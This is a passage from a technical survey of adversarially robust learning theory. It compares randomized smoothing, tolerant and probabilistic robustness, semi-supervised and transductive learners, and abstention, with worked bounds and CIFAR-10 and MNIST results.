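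An experiment by Blum and colleagues fits this account. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side, raised σ in proportion, and found similar accuracy curves at all three sizes. They took this as support for their theorem, since the certified radius was proportional to σ/√n. The similar curves also mean that the extra noise barely reduced accuracy. However, enlarged images are an easy case because they contain no new detail.

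However, averaging does not make the usual ℓ∞ attacks easy to certify. Averaging a 224 by 224 image with noise of σ = 10 down to 32 by 32 still leaves noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the full pixel range. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before smoothing. Yang and colleagues suggest collecting more information about f than its vote share, and cite a method that does this but is 100 times slower.

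### How much the tolerant theory explains

Ashtiani and colleagues present tolerance as a way to bring theory closer to practice, and cite Cohen and colleagues' work as an example of that practice. Perturb-and-smooth shares its two main steps, random noise in training and a vote at prediction time, with randomized smoothing. The tolerant theory also shows that such training can generalize to a low adversarial loss, which a certificate for a single input cannot establish.

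The tolerant theory uses uniform rather than Gaussian noise, but this is only a minor difference. Yang and colleagues show that, with uniform noise in a ball around the input, moving the input can lower the vote share by at most the fraction of the original ball that the moved ball no longer covers. In the ImageNet example with a lower bound of 0.890, uniform noise of the same typical length as the Gaussian noise would certify a radius of about 0.51, compared with 0.61 for Gaussian noise. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, uniform noise performed similarly to Gaussian noise but not better.

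The amount of noise matters much more. A tolerant learner smooths over a ball of radius γr, where γ is usually at most 1. For 28 by 28 pixel images and γ = 1, the balls around x and around a point at distance r share less than one part in 10^48 of their volume, so the vote at x gives almost no information about the vote at the attacked point. The tolerant proof relies instead on errors being rare throughout V(x). For ImageNet images and γ = 1, the permitted share of errors is below one part in 10^45,000, which is too small to verify by sampling.

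Randomized smoothing uses noise far longer than the attack. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length 194, while the certified radius in the example is 0.61. In the tolerant setting, this corresponds to a γ of about 320. Every image is within 194 of a uniform mid-grey image, so the grey image would belong to V(x) for every x. A hypothesis can give the grey image only one label, so with 1,000 equally common classes opt(V) is at least 99.9%, and a tolerant guarantee with that much smoothing would be vacuous.

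The tolerant learner must also know r before training, whereas a user of randomized smoothing chooses σ and finds out the radius for each input afterwards.

A different argument seems to explain the practice better. Suppose training on noisy inputs gives a classifier with an average error of ε₀ on fresh noisy inputs. By the radius formula, the smoothed classifier is correct throughout the ball of radius σ around x if at most 15.9% of the noisy copies of x get a wrong label. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε₀/0.159 of inputs fail this condition, so the smoothed classifier's adversarial loss at radius σ is at most 6.3·ε₀ in any dimension. This argument requires a hypothesis that is usually right under heavy random noise, rather than one that withstands every perturbation in V(x).

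The bound is still too loose to predict the measured results. In the system of Sun and colleagues with σ = 0.5, about a quarter of the images had no certified correct majority, so the average error under noise was at least about 13%. The bound on the adversarial loss at radius 0.5 is therefore at least about 80%, while the certificates limit the loss on the test images to about 36%.

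## Other relaxations: most perturbations, unlabelled data, known test inputs and abstention

Randomized smoothing needs a base classifier that labels most noisy copies of an input correctly. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) makes this the goal of learning, so a classifier may fail on a small share of each input's perturbations. Other researchers still required correct answers under attack but gave the learner unlabelled inputs, showed it the attacked test inputs in advance, or allowed it to abstain. All of this work predates the linear bounds of 2026.

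### Robustness to most perturbations

The user chooses a probability distribution over U(x), such as the uniform one, and a threshold ρ. The probabilistic loss of h on (x, y) is 1 if h gives a random perturbation drawn from this distribution a label other than y with probability greater than ρ, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example of a boundary that cuts off 0.06% of a disc, the adversarial loss is 1, but the probabilistic loss for ρ = 1% is 0.

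Robey and colleagues give an example in which ignoring errors on up to a share ρ of each perturbation set reduces the number of training examples needed. They use the 2019 construction, with one hypothesis for each subset of m centres, but replace each isolated exceptional point with a tiny region. Here m is about log₂(1/ρ) + 1, which is 8 for ρ = 1%. If errors in these regions count, the loss class has VC dimension at least m, and RERM needs on the order of log(1/ρ)/ε² examples. With the relaxed loss, the number falls to the order of 1/ε².

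The example proves less than it seems to, because all 256 hypotheses have the same probabilistic loss on every labelled input, so there is nothing to learn. The class has VC dimension 1, so the 2026 agnostic bound is also on the order of 1/ε², and that bound applies to the full adversarial loss.

The probabilistic loss does not make proper learning possible in general either. Raman and colleagues prove that for every ρ below 1, some class of VC dimension at most 1 has no proper learner, even when the perturbation sets are balls with the uniform distribution. For ρ = 1%, every hypothesis in their class mislabels the same 1% of each ball. At a vulnerable centre, a hypothesis also mislabels a small region of its own, which raises its error in that ball to just above 1%. The rest of the proof closely follows the 2019 proof.

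The difficulty comes from the sudden jump in the loss at ρ. If the loss rises gradually with the share of harmful perturbations, choosing the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on the sample works for every class of finite VC dimension d. One such loss is the share divided by ρ, capped at 1. With ρ = 1%, the loss is 1/2 if 0.5% of an input's perturbations are harmful. On the order of d/(ρε)² examples suffice, up to a logarithmic factor.

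Raman and colleagues can also keep the jump if the learner competes with a stricter benchmark, as in tolerance. The benchmark can be either the lowest probabilistic loss for some smaller share ρ\* or opt(U). For opt(U), the learner runs RERM under U and gets a hypothesis with probabilistic loss at most opt(U) + ε, again from on the order of d/(ρε)² examples. The learner does not need to know the distribution over U(x).

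The factor 1/ρ² seems avoidable here. The proof for RERM-and-smooth used a finite set C(x) that contains at least one error of every hypothesis that errs often enough. With about d/ρ points, up to a logarithmic factor, such a set works for every hypothesis that errs on more than a share ρ of U(x). The loss under C then lies between the probabilistic loss and the adversarial loss, and its loss class has VC dimension on the order of d·log(d/ρ). RERM should therefore need only about d·log(d/ρ)/ε² examples. For d = 10, ρ = 1% and ε = 0.1, that is about 6,900 instead of 69 million, ignoring constants.

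Bagging needs even fewer examples and protects against every perturbation, so sample size is no longer a reason to settle for robustness to most perturbations. RERM is still useful when the output must belong to H, because it returns a member of H and can achieve this weaker robustness even for a class with no proper robust learner.

### What an attacker can still find

A harmful perturbation may be rare under the uniform distribution and still be easy to find. If 1% of the perturbations of an input are harmful, an attacker who tries them at random has a 99% chance of finding one within 459 attempts. An attacker who can follow the model's gradients usually needs far fewer.

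The same ρ also gives less protection as the number of dimensions n grows. Suppose U(x) is a ball of radius r and the decision boundary is flat. To keep the harmful share at or below 1%, the boundary must be at least 0.93r from x in two dimensions, but only 0.083r in 784 dimensions. This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat surface through its centre. At that distance, an attacker who knows the right direction can cross the boundary with only a twelfth of the permitted perturbation.

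Robey and colleagues count this behaviour as an advantage. For data from two Gaussian clouds, they compare the loss of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed ρ above 0, while the gap for full adversarial robustness does not shrink. But the probabilistic gap shrinks because the robustness requirement approaches ordinary accuracy.

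Their experiments show the same weakness. Their training method draws random perturbations of each image and minimizes the average loss over the fraction ρ of them with the highest loss. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 with perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The third column gives the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations, and the last column gives accuracy against projected gradient descent.

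| Training method | Clean images | Correct under 99% of perturbations | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial training | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust training | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method has the best score in the third column, but almost none of its predictions stay correct under attack. On MNIST, it and adversarial training score nearly the same for random perturbations (98.54% and 98.34%, respectively), but 26.03% and 94.45% under attack. A high probabilistic score is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attackers. It is more useful for disturbances that no attacker chooses, such as sensor noise. For these, the method keeps nearly all of the accuracy on clean images that adversarial training loses.

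### What unlabelled inputs reveal

Margin areas do not depend on true labels, so a learner can look for hypotheses whose margin areas have low probability using unlabelled inputs, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones. In 2020, Ashtiani and colleagues studied the limits of this idea by giving the learner a margin oracle and an error oracle, which return the exact probabilities of the margin area and the error region, respectively, of any hypothesis in H.

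Access to both oracles is not always enough to identify the hypothesis with the lowest adversarial loss. One counterexample has seven points, all with true label 0. The attacker can move between points 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. Hypothesis A gives the label 1 to points 2 and 3, and hypothesis B gives it to points 5 and 6.

| Point | Probability under P₁ | Probability under P₂ | Where the point lies |
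|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | margin area of A |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | error region and margin area of A |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | error region of A |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0 | margin area of B |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/3 | error region and margin area of B |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0 | error region of B |
| 7 | 1/6 | 1/6 | neither |

Under both distributions, each hypothesis has error probability 1/3 and a margin area of probability 1/3, so the oracles give identical answers. But under P₁, A's errors and margin weight all fall on point 2, so its adversarial loss is 1/3, while B's is 1/2. Under P₂ the two losses are reversed.

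A learner could tell P₁ from P₂ by sampling a few points, so the example rules out only methods that estimate errors from labelled data and margins from unlabelled data and then combine the two numbers. These methods don't measure the overlap between the error region and the margin area, which requires labels inside the margin area. A variant with eight points shows that the oracles can still be insufficient when one hypothesis makes no errors and another has a margin area of probability zero.

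If a single hypothesis has both properties, the data are robustly realizable and the overlap no longer matters. The learner keeps the hypotheses that are correct on a labelled sample, discards those whose margin area has positive probability, and outputs any one that remains. This takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the output belongs to H.

The method works even for the class on which every proper learner fails. For that class, the oracle reveals which hypothesis is vulnerable only at centres that never occur in the data, and no finite sample of unlabelled inputs can replace it. However, the method is unrealistic because nobody knows these probabilities exactly.

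When the margin class has finite VC dimension, an unlabelled sample is enough. The learner looks for a hypothesis that is correct on the labelled examples and has no unlabelled input in its margin area. The number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension of H, while the number of unlabelled examples depends on the VC dimension of the margin class, which may be much larger.

For thresholds with shifts of up to 1, suppose the learner knows that 1 has label 0 and 9 has label 1, and also sees the unlabelled inputs 3 and 6. A threshold t has the input x in its margin area when x − 1 < t ≤ x + 1. Once the learner excludes these intervals for all four inputs, only thresholds with 4 < t ≤ 5 or 7 < t ≤ 8 remain. The unlabelled inputs reveal these two gaps in the data, and the label of 6 would determine which gap is right.

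### Trading labelled examples for unlabelled ones

In some problems, almost all the information needed for robust learning is in the inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of inputs, and every hypothesis labels the first member of each pair 1 and the second 0. The attacker can move either member to a point between them, which a hypothesis can label either way. Only one member of each pair occurs in the data, and the learner has to find out which one so that it can give the middle point the same label. To do this it must see an input from most of the pairs, but it needs no labels.

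Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, identify the dimension that governs the number of labels needed. Their VC_U dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which H can realize every pattern of labels while staying constant on each input's perturbation set. It never exceeds the VC dimension. In the example with pairs, the VC dimension is 1,000 but the VC_U dimension is 0, because no input can robustly receive both labels. For linear classifiers on inputs in a ball of radius 1, with attacks of length 0.1, the VC_U dimension is on the order of 100, regardless of the number of features.

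Their learner takes four steps:

1. Treat each hypothesis as undefined, and therefore wrong, at every input in its margin area.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn this modified class under the ordinary loss. Call the result h₁.
3. Let h₁ label the unlabelled inputs.
4. Run any agnostic robust learner on the newly labelled sample, and output its classifier h₂.

The first step lowers the VC dimension of the class to the VC_U dimension. On realizable data, h₁ has error at most ε/3, but it may be easy to attack. The best hypothesis in H disagrees with the labels from h₁ on at most a fraction ε/3 of inputs, so its adversarial loss on the newly labelled data is at most ε/3. The robust learner adds at most ε/3 to this loss. The labels from h₁ are wrong on at most a fraction ε/3 of inputs, so the true adversarial loss of h₂ is at most ε.

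The learner needs on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the VC_U dimension. It also needs as many unlabelled inputs as the robust learner in the fourth step requires. In 2022 that number was on the order of d·d\*/ε, where d\* is the dual VC dimension. The agnostic bound that Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in 2026 reduces it to the order of d/ε, because the best hypothesis has a loss of at most ε/3 on this sample. For a linear classifier with 10,000 features, attacks of length 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms.

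The 2026 bounds also remove part of the benefit of unlabelled data. Attias and colleagues note that without the first step, the method needs on the order of d labelled examples, which was already an exponential improvement in 2022. Supervised learners now achieve the same rate without unlabelled data. The remaining reduction, from d to k, can be arbitrarily large, but it applies only to labels. The total number of labelled and unlabelled examples must still be at least on the order of the robust shattering dimension divided by ε, unless the labelled sample alone is large enough for ordinary supervised learning.

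On agnostic data, the learner guarantees only an adversarial loss of at most 3·opt(U) + ε. If the best hypothesis has a loss of 10%, the output may have a loss of slightly more than 30%. The factor of 3 arises because h₁ mislabels up to about 10% of the unlabelled inputs. The best hypothesis may then have a loss of 20% on the new labels, and the incorrect labels can add another 10% to the true loss of h₂.

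Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A guarantee of opt(U) + ε requires a number of labels on the order of the robust shattering dimension divided by ε², even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. With a number of labels proportional only to k, no learner can achieve a factor below 3/2 for every class. The 2022 paper did not settle where the best factor lies between 3/2 and 3.

This learner may output a predictor outside H, and Attias and colleagues prove that for some classes it must, even with arbitrarily large finite numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples. It also uses complicated subroutines. Ashtiani and colleagues showed in 2025 that tolerance allows a simpler semi-supervised learner with comparable bounds, which outputs a smoothed version of a hypothesis in H.

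The argument for RERM-and-smooth suggests why this is possible. Suppose opt(V) = 0 and the learner has a large set of inputs, a random part of which is labelled. It can pick a hypothesis that is constant on V(x) for every input x in the set and correct on the labelled part, then smooth it over W. Hypotheses that are constant on every such V(x) can produce only a limited number of label patterns on the inputs, so a few labels suffice to find one that is correct on nearly all of them. An argument using the finite sets C(x) then extends this low loss to fresh data. This takes roughly d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε unlabelled inputs. Tolerance still simplifies the computation, but it increases the amount of unlabelled data needed.

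### Seeing the attacked test inputs first

Many systems process inputs in batches, such as the messages that arrived overnight. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, let the learner see the whole batch before labelling any of it. The n labelled training examples and n test inputs come from the same distribution. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and all of these examples and inputs, and replaces each test input x with some z in U(x). The learner then receives the altered batch and must label most of it correctly.

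When U(x) is the ball of radius r around x, the learner looks for a hypothesis in H that gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius r around each training input and is constant on the ball of radius r around each altered test input. The ball around an altered test input contains the original input, so the hypothesis gives both the same label.

Suppose the four training examples are again 1 and 3 with label 0 and 6 and 9 with label 1, and the attacker can shift inputs by up to 0.5. The training examples allow any threshold above 3.5 and up to 5.5. The attacker moves a test input from 3.5 to 4. A threshold of 3.8 would label it incorrectly, but that threshold does not give the same label to every point between 3.5 and 4.5. Of the thresholds the training examples allow, only those above 4.5 do, and they all correctly label the input 0.

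A suitable hypothesis is certain to exist only if some hypothesis in H is robust to perturbations of twice the attacker's radius r, because the altered input may be r away from the original and the hypothesis must be constant within distance r of the altered input. The benchmark is therefore opt(V), where V(x) is the ball of radius 2r around x, which corresponds to a tolerance of γ = 1. For other perturbation types, V(x) contains every input that has at least one possible perturbation in common with x.

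The proof reduces the problem to the unaltered inputs. Any mistake on an altered test input is also a mistake on the original. The training and test inputs together are 2n random examples, split at random into two halves. For a fixed pattern of labels, the chance that more than εn mistakes all fall in the test half and none in the training half is at most 2^(−εn). A class of VC dimension d produces at most about (2n)^d patterns, so with probability at least 1 − δ the share of mistakes in the batch is at most

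(d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, guaranteeing an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence takes about 2,600 training examples and as many test inputs. If no hypothesis meets both conditions, the learner picks one that comes closest to meeting them, and the guarantee weakens to 2·opt(V) plus a term on the order of √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

In ordinary learning, a method for batches of test inputs can be turned into a method for single inputs. The learner mixes the new input with some of its training inputs and treats them all as a test batch. Montasser and colleagues explain that this fails under attack because the batch guarantee allows a few errors, and so relies on the attacker having to spread its damage over the whole batch. When only one input in the batch is new, the attacker can concentrate on that input.

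This method is no longer necessary to reduce the number of examples needed, because a classifier trained by bagging can label any batch, competes with opt(U) instead of opt(V), and has a better rate. The 2021 method still has an advantage when the attacker has also moved the training inputs within their perturbation sets. Its guarantee then holds if the training labels are correct, whereas the 2026 proofs assume unaltered training data.

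Its output also belongs to H, even for classes with no proper robust learner. This property is weaker than it sounds, because the hypothesis only has to be robust around these training and test inputs. It may be vulnerable everywhere else, and the next batch requires another training run. Montasser and colleagues also point out that the learner can make any labelling of a batch proper by replacing it with the closest labelling that H allows, which at most doubles the error on realizable data.

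### Permission to abstain

All the guarantees so far assume limits on how the attacker may change an input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows any test inputs, but in exchange lets the learner decline to label some of them. The learner again sees the test batch in advance. For any true rule in a class of finite VC dimension, it guarantees a low rate of wrong answers on the test inputs and a low rate of rejections on inputs from the training distribution. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner. The learner is efficient if it can call ERM.

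No guarantee of this kind existed before, even for intervals on a line. Intervals also show why abstention is necessary. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 10, and those at or above 6 have label 1. The true interval starts near 6, but it could end at 10 or at 1,000. If every test input is 15, a learner that must answer may be wrong on all of them, while one that can abstain rejects 15 and still answers on nearly all inputs like those it was trained on.

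Seeing the test batch in advance keeps the learner from abstaining too often. Suppose again that we are learning single-point classifiers, and that all the training labels are 0. Any point missing from the training data could be the point p with label 1, so a learner that abstained whenever it was unsure would reject almost every new input. If the learner sees a batch of 1,000 inputs first, it can reject only the values that appear more than ten times in the batch and never in the training data, and label everything else 0. Only p can get the wrong label, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes. If the training sample is large enough, the rejected values are also rare under the training distribution.

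This guarantee compares each answer with the true label of the test input itself, so it does not assume that labels stay constant under perturbation. The 2026 bounds do not replace it, because they cover only test inputs in U(x) and require an answer to every one. The guarantee does not limit rejections under attack, so an attacker who moves every input in a batch away from the training distribution may cause the learner to reject the whole batch. A spam filter can pass rejected messages to a person, but abstention does not protect a system that must act immediately on every input.
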